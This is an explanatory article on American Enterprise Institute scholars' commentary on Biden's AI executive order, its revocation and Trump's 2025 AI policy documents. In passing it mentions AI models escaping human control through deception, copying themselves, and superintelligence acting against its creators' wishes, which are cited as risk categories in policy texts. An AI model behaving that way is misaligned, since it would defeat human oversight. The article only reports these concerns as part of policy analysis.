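# The American Enterprise Institute on Biden's AI executive order and the Trump administration's AI policy

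## AEI and what the Biden order required of AI developers

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is a public policy think tank in Washington, founded in 1938. According to HeinOnline's *American Enterprise Institute* page, its scholars' research advocates free enterprise. Several of them have written about federal policy on artificial intelligence, mostly in favor of fast development and light regulation. Much of that writing concerns Executive Order 14110 (the Biden order), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, and the documents that replaced it. The Biden order's most contested provision required developers of the largest AI models to tell the government what they were training and how their models performed in safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

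The American Enterprise Institute's *Support AEI* page describes the organization as nonpartisan, with "no institutional positions" and no funding from governments at home or abroad. Its money comes from individuals, foundations and corporations. AEI spokesperson Keller (2023) said scholars are free to disagree with management and with each other. They do share a leaning, though, and AEI's center for technology, science and energy places itself in a "center-right tradition" and promises policy "without falling into populism and doomerism."

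Five people appear repeatedly in the debate over federal AI policy. James Pethokoukis, a senior fellow, analyzes US economic policy and edits the AEIdeas blog; the Foresight Institute's *James Pethokoukis* page also lists his book *The Conservative Futurist* (2023). Will Rinehart, another senior fellow, studies the political economy of technology, including AI regulation. John Bailey, a nonresident senior fellow, works on technology in education and the workforce. He explained his optimism about AI on the EqualAI podcast episode *Maintaining Optimism in a World of AI Opportunity and Risk*. Bronwyn Howell, also a nonresident senior fellow, is on the faculty of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand and discussed her work on the regulation of new technologies on an American Enterprise Institute podcast. Michael M. Rosen's work is less directly about policy. His book *Like Silicon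 from Clay*, the subject of a March 2025 event listed in the American Enterprise Institute's *Research Archive*, looks at AI through Jewish legends of golems and dybbuks.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct agencies to write reports, guidance and draft regulations, and it can decide how the government buys and uses technology. It can place duties on private companies only if the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president that power, and courts can check whether it does. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman lacked the power to seize steel mills during the Korean War.

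Congress does not vote on an executive order, so the next president can cancel it with a signature. Regulations are harder to undo, because a new administration normally has to repeat the process of public notice and comment to repeal a completed rule. Even a long order is therefore easy to reverse if agencies have not finished any rules under it by the time the president who signed it leaves office.

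Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, put the Biden order at just under 20,000 words, making it the third longest of more than nine thousand presidential orders. In his congressional testimony, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he counted 136 deliverables, including 32 guidance documents and eleven proposed regulations. He accepted that the president had authority for many of these, because they told federal agencies to gather information or manage their own use of AI. He objected to section 4.2, which extended beyond the agencies to private companies.

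### The reporting requirement

In section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports on large models and large computing clusters.

The reporting requirement applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The term meant a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values that a model acquires in training). The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Biden's order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even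 if its developer added safeguards to keep users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

Such a company had to report on its current and planned training, including the physical and digital security of that training. It had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights, which are its trained parameters, and how it protected them. This requirement was about theft as much as safety, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. The company also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to find a model's flaws or make it do something harmful, and what it had done to fix the problems.

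Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidelines for those tests. Until then, companies had to submit the results of any red-team tests they had already run on four subjects: biological weapons, discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

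Section 4.2 did not let the government forbid a training run or hold back a release. It is less clear whether the section required companies to run tests. Chilson quotes a letter in which twenty state attorneys general read it as an obligation "to conduct various tests based on federal regulations." The wording only partly supports that reading, because until NIST issued its guidance, a company that had run no tests had no results to submit.

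The duty to report computing clusters was simpler and applied more widely. Any individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to tell the government the cluster's location and computing power.

Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. The dispute over the Defense Production Act does not affect this part of the order, which has a separate legal basis. In the letter to the Speaker of the House that opens the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden based it on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

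### The thresholds, with an example

No one can be sure before training whether a model will be good at designing pathogens, so Biden based the requirement on quantities that a company knows in advance. Commerce could later revise these thresholds. A general model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations on numbers). For a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A computing cluster was covered if it had all its machines in a single data center, network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

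Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision then common in training. A cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold.

A cluster exactly at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at full theoretical speed, would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations for general models.

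No real cluster runs at full theoretical speed. Chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some of them fail. Large training runs commonly achieve something like 30 to 50 percent of the maximum, and the time grows in proportion:

| Share of theoretical speed | Time to 10^26 operations (general model) | Time to 10^23 operations (biological model) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.6 days | 17 minutes |
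| 50% | 23.1 days | 33 minutes |
| 40% | 28.9 days | 42 minutes |
| 30% | 38.6 days | 56 minutes |

A developer could also reach the model threshold on a cluster too small to report. A cluster with half the reportable capacity, running at 40 percent utilization, would do so in about 58 days. The government could learn from cluster reports who was able to train a very large model within weeks, and the model duty also applied to developers who took longer. The last column shows how much stricter Biden's order was about biology. A cluster of the reportable size would pass the biological threshold in under an hour, and a far smaller one could pass it in a few weeks.

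### The Defense Production Act dispute

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for the power to demand these reports. Congress passed the act in 1950 so that the government could direct industry during the Korean War. Ashley Mehra, then a Yale law student, explains its structure in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, a research center that generally favors markets over regulation. Title I lets the president put some contracts ahead of all others, and Title III lets the president pay for more production through loans, guarantees and subsidies. Title VII holds the remaining powers, including one to demand information. Congress has repeatedly widened the act's definition of "national defense," adding energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 2001.

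Presidents have used the act freely to get more of something made. Carter funded research into synthetic fuels with it, Trump directed General Motors and General Electric to make ventilators, and Biden sped up the production of baby formula. Section 4.2 of the AI order instead used the act to request documents. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) nonetheless presented the order as another routine use of the act.

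Chilson based his objection on that difference. He argued that the act exists to spur production, but Biden was using it to supervise commercial products on an "ongoing" basis, from companies that might have no government contracts. He added that lawmaking belongs to Congress, which had dozens of AI bills before it, and that the act is an emergency power and AI presented no emergency. The last point is his weakest, because the act's text, which Mehra quotes, refers to defense requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency."

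Biden cited the act without naming a specific clause. Both critics concluded that he must have meant section 705, which entitles the president to obtain information "necessary or appropriate" to the enforcement or administration of the act. Mehra argues that those words tie the power to the act's real purpose, the supply of critical goods, and that AI was not in short supply. She also finds Biden's reasons too vague, since they included bias, job losses and misinformation. That criticism is partly misplaced, because she takes those reasons from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2 required reports on biological weapons, software exploits and the theft of model weights, which are much closer to defense.

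Section 705 also lets the president collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, a provision Mehra quotes but does not answer. Commerce relied on it when drafting a permanent rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have amended the department's existing regulations on industrial base surveys. Chilson had anticipated this argument and replied that such surveys usually help the government decide where to pay for more capacity, which Biden had no plan to do.

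A survey of who owns the large computing clusters and who is training the large models looks easy to defend under the act's text. The demand for red-team results is harder to defend, because a test of whether a chatbot will help make a pathogen reveals little about industrial capacity. The government's better argument for it is that the act counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defense, a purpose that section 4.2 of the order expressly invoked. Mehra herself thought courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, so her dispute with Biden is partly about how he justified the demand. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

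### What happened before the revocation

Developers did begin reporting. As the 90-day deadline arrived in late January 2024, Newsday (2024) carried an Associated Press report that the administration was about to put the disclosure requirement into effect. In a fact sheet on its accomplishments one year after the signing, the White House said agencies had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report vital information, including safety and security test results.

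The permanent rule never got past the proposal that Commerce published on 11 September 2024. According to the law firm Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, developers and cluster owners would report every quarter on their plans for the following six months, and the department would then send follow-up questions. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but raised the network speed that defined a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as not finalized in an entry based on a copy from mid-November 2024. Commerce had not completed it when Trump took office two months later, so he had no final reporting rule to repeal.

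The reporting requirement was a small part of the order. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski 2024) describes sections that directed agencies to combat unlawful discrimination by AI systems, called for a study of AI's effects on the labor market, and sped up visas for foreign AI specialists. Biden also told the government to manage the risks of its own use of AI and to hire more people who understood it.

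The Trump administration lists its own AI documents on the government site AI.gov, under the title *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. These are the ones that matter most for what followed:

- 20 January 2025: "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions," which revoked the Biden order.
- 23 January 2025: Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (the January 2025 order), which replaced it.
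- 23 July 2025: "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan), along with orders on AI exports, data center permits and "woke AI" in the federal government.
- 11 December 2025: "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI," an order aimed at state AI laws.
- 2 June 2026: "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" (the June 2026 order), on voluntary government access to the most capable models before release.

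## AEI on the Biden order and its revocation

### Pethokoukis's case against haste

On the day Biden signed the order, the New York Post ran an attack on it by James Pethokoukis, *Biden threatens to stifle US tech innovation*. Pethokoukis (2023) argued that the greatest danger from AI was a rush to regulate it. He called the fear that AI would take everyone's jobs "ahistorical" and the fear that it would kill everyone "science fiction." ChatGPT had been public for eleven months, and he thought nobody yet knew which problems would be most serious or how to handle them.

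Pethokoukis first objected that Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make leading AI companies hand over their red-team results, when they had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. He expected more compulsion, citing Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, who predicted that agencies would quietly turn voluntary guidelines into binding rules while Congress did nothing. Pethokoukis also objected to Biden's encouragement of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. He thought its chair, Lina Khan, was too eager to use the agency's broad powers against the biggest technology companies.

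But he also thought early rules might help those companies. Few firms could build advanced models, and quick regulation might favor Microsoft and Google over newcomers, so he was not surprised that some large companies wanted Washington to step in. This worry is about regulatory capture, in which rules come to favor the established firms they should restrain. The two fears are compatible, because an antitrust case hurts a large firm, while a fixed compliance cost hurts small firms more than large ones.

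Much of the article is about economic growth. American productivity growth slowed about fifty years ago, and Pethokoukis wrote that without this slowdown Americans would be as much as 50 percent richer. That is a loss of about 0.8 percentage points of growth a year, compounded over fifty years. He cares so much about delay because small annual differences add up. If AI added one percentage point to annual growth, starting a year late would leave incomes about 1 percent lower in every year that followed. He also cited the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who argue that AI able to automate research could bring very rapid or even unbounded growth.

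Pethokoukis is less even-handed here than he might be. He takes seriously, as economics, the idea of a machine that does enough research to produce unbounded growth, but he dismisses in two words the idea of one that escapes human control. Both are equally remote from experience, and much the same ability would make both possible.

He argued that AI was not a "Wild West" in the meantime, because consumer protection law and an active court system already applied to AI products. He wanted the government to address specific problems as they arose and to fund research into future regulation. He added that a federally funded "moonshot on AI safety" would be worth considering if time was short. He remained opposed in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed Vice President Vance, writing in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (Pethokoukis, 2026) that the right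 answer had not changed.

Pethokoukis also sent a newsletter on the day of the signing, "What's Really at Stake If We Get AI Regulation Wrong." Thierer (2024) cited it in testimony to a House subcommittee to support the claim that a strong technology industry strengthens the United States in its competition with China.

### Two milder verdicts

AEI's *The Biden AI Executive Order* (2023), posted on the AEIdeas blog on 3 November, divided the order between two of Biden's public images, the menacing "Dark Brandon" and the kindly "Uncle Joe." The writer blamed Dark Brandon for a coming wave of regulation that could lead to regulatory capture and stifle innovation, and credited Uncle Joe with sensible plans for workers, including funding for AI education and training. The writer approved of most of these plans, especially the provisions to attract foreign AI specialists and build expertise inside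 federal agencies.

The exception was a report on job losses and skills, which the writer believed the labor secretary had to publish within 180 days. Federal labor market data could not support such a report. Mason Bishop, an AEI colleague, had compared the system that produces the data to a 1930s workforce agency in the age of the iPhone. Expert forecasts gave little help because some researchers predicted that automation would put tens of millions out of work, while others found employment growing in the sectors most exposed to it. AI also fits badly into the categories that statisticians use. The writer drew on the work of Julia Lane, a labor economist at New York University, who describes AI as an "industry of ideas" that grows out of universities, laboratories and private firms. Lane proposed rebuilding the data system on the model of the agricultural extension service, through which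 land-grant universities advise farmers, so that local planners could use the results.

The writer seems to have confused two provisions. The quoted phrase about "job-displacement risks" comes from an instruction to the labor secretary to publish best practices for employers, which did not call for a forecast. Biden did order two reports within 180 days, according to the text of section 6 on HackerNoon. The Council of Economic Advisers had to describe AI's effects on the labor market, and the labor secretary had to assess how well agencies could support displaced workers. The objection about data applies fully to the first report but much less to the second.

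The complaint outlasted the order. In January 2025, an article from IRIS (2025), a research institute at the University of Michigan, still called the federal data "painfully outdated." It also described a joint project of AEI, Stanford and New York University to set up a nonprofit institute that would combine government, education and business data on jobs and skills.

M. Anthony Mills, another AEI scholar, called the order "a decidedly mixed bag" in *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Mills 2023), published in The New Atlantis. He wrote that it avoided the most aggressive proposals but strained the intent of the Defense Production Act. His broader objection was that regulators ask how to reach agreed goals safely but seldom ask which goals are worth having. He proposed an advisory council on AI ethics, modeled on the bioethics council that President George W. Bush created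 in 2001 under Leon Kass. That council published its disagreements. In 2002 its members unanimously opposed cloning to produce children but split seven to ten on allowing it for medical research. A similar council could have improved public debate about AI, but it would have complemented the reporting requirement more than replaced it, because it would not have told the government what the largest models could do.

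### How the criticisms fit the order's text

A license requires a company to get permission before it acts, but Biden's order required only reports. Axios' *AI+* (2023) made the same point two days after the signing and noted that companies would not have to disclose their training data either. Thierer's charge that Biden treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent" therefore describes a licensing system that the order did not create. Will Rinehart, who had not yet joined AEI, was more exact in *Unpacking the Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He was thankful that Biden had proposed neither licenses nor a pause, but he thought the reporting requirement might still raise a First Amendment problem because it compelled companies to speak.

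Pethokoukis was right, however, that the reports were compulsory. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* explained that companies could be in legal jeopardy if they ignored the requirement while the order stood.

The charge that the order favored large firms is harder to sustain, because the threshold for general models exempted nearly everyone else. *Biden's Weak and Patchy Executive Order "Regulating" AI* (Strether 2023) quotes the consultancy Krebs Stamos Group, which placed the threshold just above the state of the art. Rinehart expected the reporting requirement to reach all the major developers, and pointed to eight companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that had just agreed to give governments deeper access to their models. If Pethokoukis was right that few firms could build such models, the requirement applied to only those firms.

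The threshold for biological models was much lower, so a newcomer could exceed it. In June 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations, ten times the biological threshold. EvolutionaryScale would have been a better example for Pethokoukis of a small firm with a new compliance burden than any rival of Microsoft.

The order's text supports Thierer's prediction about voluntary guidelines more than its defenders usually admit. In section 4.3, the White House told the Department of Homeland Security to work NIST's voluntary risk management framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, officials had to "take steps for the Federal Government to mandate such guidelines," in whole or in part. This is close to what Thierer predicted, though it applied only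 to owners and operators of infrastructure.

Pethokoukis had less evidence for what he said about the FTC. Biden's directions to "agencies" did not cover independent regulators, and the clause on the FTC only encouraged it to consider using powers it already had, which Khan was already willing to do. Rinehart doubted that she could have done much with them anyway. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it settles a major economic or political question.

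Biden also partly agreed with Pethokoukis about existing law. His order promised to enforce existing consumer protection laws, along with "appropriate safeguards" against fraud, bias and other harms. They disagreed over whether punishing harm afterwards is enough. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* (2023) compares the critics' position to letting anyone buy a hammer and prosecuting the people who hit someone with one. That approach works well when each misuse does limited damage and the police can find the culprit, but it works badly for a biological weapon, which was the first danger on Biden's list.

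Rinehart (2025), by then at AEI, made a more careful case for waiting in *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, which borrowed the idea of a real option from finance: the right, without the obligation, to make an investment later. A regulator who waits keeps such an option, and should act now only if the net benefit of a rule today is greater than the value of being able to decide later with better information. Rinehart aimed this at state bills in Texas and Virginia, and it is a good argument against detailed rules for a young technology. Applied to the Biden order, however, it supports requiring reports on large training runs. Waiting is valuable only if the regulator learns something in the meantime, and such reports are a way to learn without much burden.

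### The defenders' case and fifteen months of evidence

The order's defenders relied on that last point. *Biden's AI Executive Order Will Actually Decrease Regulation in the Long Run*, published in International Policy Digest in 2024, notes that AI companies know far more about their models than the government does. Its writer expected the government to regulate AI eventually, whichever party was in power, and argued that informed officials would write narrower rules. The writer considered the coming rules for critical infrastructure the only real regulation to emerge from the order, and a model of how to keep regulation proportionate. Section 4.3 contains some support for both this writer, who saw restraint, and Thierer, who saw a back door to regulation.

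Experts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defense think tank, mostly welcomed the order. In CNAS (2023), a collection of their reactions, Paul Scharre wrote that notification, shared red-team results and NIST's testing standards would together ensure rigorous testing of the most powerful systems before release. He overstated the order's effect, since section 4.2 did not clearly require companies to run any tests. His colleague Tim Fist, who was more cautious, thought the duty to share results would push companies in a safer direction. But he doubted that the government could block an unsafe model, and said anyone who wanted stronger rules should wait for Congress.

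The order was in force for just under fifteen months, long enough to check some of its critics' predictions. The easiest to check is that it would delay AI development. American companies kept releasing stronger models throughout, including OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. They might have moved faster without the order, but no slowdown is visible, and the reporting requirement had little power to cause one because it imposed no waiting period.

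The FTC became more active, as Pethokoukis had predicted, but by January 2025 the increase seemed smaller than he had expected. The agency had an open investigation into the dealings of Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which Rinehart listed among the government's existing tools, but it had not issued a general rule on AI development.

Rinehart worried in 2023 that early technical choices would become difficult to change. His example was a 1986 law that requires a warrant for emails only until they are 180 days old, because nobody in 1986 expected people to store them for longer. The Biden order was revoked before its choices could become difficult to change, although California put the order's threshold of 10^26 operations into its 2025 law on frontier models.

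Two other predictions were never fairly tested. If Homeland Security finished its infrastructure guidelines on schedule, in late April 2024, the work on making them mandatory was due around 23 December, four weeks before Trump took office. The effect on competition would have depended on the permanent reporting rule, which Commerce did not complete. The defenders' promise of narrower rules in the long run was also untested for that reason.

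### The revocation and the January 2025 order

On 20 January 2025, the day he revoked the Biden order, Trump also froze pending regulation. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, the freeze stopped agencies from proposing new rules or finishing those under way, pending a review. The freeze covered the draft reporting rule. Kevin Frazier, writing in Lawfare the next day, expected the new administration to care less about safeguards and more about encouraging AI development. In *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (2025), he described the main loss as the infrastructure Biden had begun to build for testing frontier models.

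Three days later Trump signed the replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which is little more than a page long. It set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, the economy and national security. Its opening section calls for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas."

Trump gave his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days, until 22 July, to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until they could do so. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18, which governed how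 federal agencies use and buy AI.

Trump's new order sets up a process for deciding which policies to cancel, but its operative sections cancel none by name. The Biden order had already been revoked. News reports made the new order sound more destructive than it was. The Associated Press story by O'Brien and Parvini (2025) led with the revocation of past policies, and the order's own statement of purpose uses the same verb. The reporting requirement ended with the Biden order, and Trump did not replace that requirement. His new order does not mention safety tests, frontier models or the AI Safety Institute that the Commerce Department had set up under Biden.

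Much of Biden's AI policy survived Trump's first week in office. The R Street Institute, which welcomed the revocation, acknowledged that many policies from the Biden order would remain and that Trump might keep some of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Trump had not repealed Biden's separate, week-old order on AI data centers or yet taken a position on Biden's pending limits on chip exports.

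### Reactions from AEI

AEI's *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025) appeared on AEIdeas the day after Trump signed the replacement order. Michael Rosen probably wrote it, since the writer mentions a forthcoming book on AI policy and AEI held an event on Rosen's *Like Silicon from Clay* that March. The writer had called for repeal a week earlier and now welcomed it, arguing that Biden's "top-down, one-size-fits-all" order had threatened to stifle innovation and invite regulatory capture.

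It is fair to call the order "top-down" but not "one-size-fits-all", because Biden set separate thresholds for general and biological models and gave different tasks to the departments responsible for energy, finance and labor. The post adds no evidence on regulatory capture to what Pethokoukis had written in 2023, although the writer had fifteen months of experience to draw on. It does not name any firm the order protected or any model it delayed.

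Most of the post covers other events of that week, and it does not discuss the new order. The writer's main sign of a changed climate was Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to invest $500 billion in American data centers. The post spreads the sum over a decade, but OpenAI's announcement said four years. The writer repeated a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Trump he launched the project because of the election result. Altman's compliment to a new president is weak evidence about the effects of regulation, and construction at Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024 while the Biden order was in force. A White House announcement with some of the industry's largest companies also fits poorly with a warning about regulatory capture, since established firms can gain as much from a president's favor as from a rule.

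The post ends with a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything, possibly by 2027 and probably not much later. The writer places Trump among those who expect AI this capable, but does not consider whether that expectation strengthens the case for knowing what the largest developers are training.

Rinehart's column on real options came out about a week after the revocation but does not discuss it. He did criticize another decision from the administration's first days, the dismissal of a board that was investigating Chinese intrusions into American internet providers.

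## AEI on the July 2025 AI Action Plan

Trump's advisers published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025, a day after the deadline in his January 2025 order. Its main authors were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a quotation from Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance."

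The administration had asked for public comments until 15 March, and NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 of them. Will Rinehart and his co-authors also wrote a response for AEI. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), AEI's web page for a panel discussion, dates the response to 26 March. It also calls the plan "legislation," although Congress had no part in it. The plan recommends about a hundred actions for federal agencies, without budget figures or deadlines.

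Trump signed three executive orders on the same day. Unlike the plan, they bind federal agencies, as the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *AI in every home* explains. One speeds up federal permits for data centers, another promotes exports of American AI technology, and the third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," restricts which language models agencies can buy.

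### The three pillars

The longest of the plan's three pillars is about innovation. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) begins this pillar with deregulation. The White House science office would ask businesses which federal rules hold them back, and agencies would revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The plan also aims to encourage open-weight models, retrain workers, build automated laboratories and spread AI through the government and the military.

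The infrastructure pillar is mostly about permits and electricity. Federal agencies often have to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it, and the AI Action Plan proposed exempting data center work from these studies if it normally has no significant effect. The plan also called for opening federal land to data centers, keeping existing power plants from closing too early and connecting new power sources that operators can turn on when needed.

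Under the international pillar, the government would help American companies sell allies complete packages of chips, models and software, while tightening controls on what reaches adversaries. Pethokoukis described this as building strong partnerships, but it includes some coercion. If allies undercut American export controls, the Action Plan recommends using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends those controls to foreign goods made with American technology. The same pillar also covers biosecurity and the testing of frontier models.

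### Pethokoukis on what the plan leaves out

On the day the plan was published, James Pethokoukis assessed it in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* (2025). He called its approach "proactionary rather than precautionary," meaning that the government would promote AI and deal with harms as they appeared, instead of restricting it until someone showed it was safe. He agreed with the plan that no comprehensive set of rules could manage AI effectively.

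Pethokoukis expected critics to complain about missing consumer protections and safeguards against biased algorithms, and suggested that existing law might deal with those problems better than new rules for AI. But the AI Action Plan recommended reviewing every FTC investigation begun under Biden to ensure that none rested on a theory of liability that "unduly" burdened AI innovation. It also recommended modifying or setting aside past FTC orders on the same ground. These recommendations, which Pethokoukis did not mention, weaken his case for relying on existing consumer law because they call for enforcing it less.

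He mainly criticized the plan for ignoring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. In 2023 he had dismissed the fear of human extinction as "science fiction." Now he worried that machines might outthink their creators and act against their wishes, a chance he called "likely not zero." He cited "Superintelligence Strategy," a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that recommends deterrence between states, tighter control of computing power and rigorous testing of whether models do what their developers intend.

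Neither term appears in the three pillars, but the plan does recommend research that people worried about AGI would want. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the Pentagon, would lead a program on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), methods for controlling AI systems and ways to make them harder to attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, would test frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, AI safety groups received the document fairly well.

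These provisions answer Pethokoukis better on research than on governance. The AI Action Plan says interpretability should be studied because unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. It treats the problem mainly as an obstacle to using AI, and its list of risks omits one named in Biden's order, a model's ability to escape human control through deception. CAISI would test models "in partnership with" their developers, but no developer would have to take part. The plan also doesn't explain what the government should do if a test showed that a model was dangerous.

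The AI Action Plan went further on computing power than Pethokoukis acknowledged. It proposed using location features in advanced chips to check that none had reached hostile countries, and new export controls on the components of chipmaking machines. But the purpose of these measures was to stay ahead of rivals. As Pethokoukis summarized it, "Superintelligence Strategy" warns that advanced AI could set off arms races and sabotage between states. He recommended that paper while praising a plan to win the AI race, and did not explain how to win the race while avoiding those dangers.

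### Bailey on open models, sandboxes and workers

John Bailey was more satisfied. In AEI's *The AI Action Plan* (2025), posted on AEIdeas on 25 July, he called the plan's support for open-weight models one of the most striking departures from Biden's policy. He expected people in poorer countries to get AI mainly through open models. He argued that if the United States unnecessarily restricted its own models, those people would turn to Chinese ones that might carry authoritarian values and security risks.

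The departure from Biden was smaller than Bailey suggested. Biden had ordered a study of open-weight models, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised the government to monitor them but not yet restrict them. The Action Plan went further by encouraging open models, though its measures were modest. It called for a better financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics could avoid long contracts with the big cloud companies. It also proposed more computing power for researchers and meetings to promote open models among smaller businesses. Developers would still decide whether to release their models' weights.

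Bailey did not discuss the main objection to open weights, which is that a developer cannot recall a model after people have downloaded it. This affects the plan's testing program. If CAISI discovered after release that an open model could help someone make a pathogen, nobody could withdraw the copies, so testing would have to happen before release. The authors did not specify when it should happen.

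Bailey considered regulatory sandboxes one of the plan's most underappreciated strengths. In a sandbox, companies try out products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Regulators would learn how a technology works and might notice its risks before many people used it. Rinehart's argument for waiting to regulate depends on the same kind of learning. The plan named the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission as agencies that could help set up sandboxes, whose participants would share their data and results.

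Bailey's example was the Coalition for Health AI, which brings government and industry together to develop best practices for AI in medicine. By that description it is closer to a standards group than to a sandbox, because writing best practices does not require a regulator to relax any rules. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and lighter regulation, also supports sandboxes, but its *The New US AI Action Plan's Missed Opportunity* complained that the plan has little detail on how to design or run them. Those details matter because if nobody measures the effect of waiving a rule, the agency has deregulated without learning anything.

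Bailey highlighted the AI Workforce Research Hub, a proposed Labor Department unit that would study AI's effects on jobs. He wrote that the plan emphasized the need for better, near-real-time labor market data, but the plan's text is less ambitious. It would have statistical agencies study those effects "by using data they already collect," including a Census Bureau survey on business trends. That survey appears every two weeks, but it covers firms and cannot follow a worker who loses a job. In 2023, the AEIdeas post on the Biden order had called existing federal data inadequate for this purpose, and the Action Plan mainly proposed analyzing the same data more often.

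### The panel of 29 July

Bailey moderated a discussion of the plan at AEI the following week, with Rinehart and two outside guests. Bailey (2025) summarized it on 5 August in *A Deep Dive Into the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*.

Rinehart argued that data centers, chip factories and power grids had become instruments of geopolitical competition as well as technical assets, and Bailey's summary endorses the plan's priority on faster permits. The president has limited power to speed them up. Paige Lambermont of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made the general point in Utility Dive that "only so much of this can be done by executive power alone." A data center on private land, for example, may need little or no federal environmental review, but it still needs local zoning approval and a connection to the grid.

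Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, was the most worried about jobs. She expected automation of office and other cognitive work to disrupt some occupations, especially those that women hold, faster than education and training systems could respond. The panelists wanted a new approach to the safety net and to helping people change jobs. The plan relies mainly on training. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes the plan's workforce proposals as primarily about AI literacy. The proposals include rapid retraining for displaced workers, but the Labor Department would have to pay for it from existing discretionary funds. Training also doesn't settle how people will cover their living expenses while they look for new work.

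The other guest, Miles Brundage, is a former head of policy research at OpenAI who runs an institute that promotes independent evaluation of frontier models. Summarizing Brundage's remarks, Bailey wrote that the plan "champions a financial audit-style model" for safety and security. This is a mistake, because the plan's three pillars contain no recommendation for independent or third-party audits.

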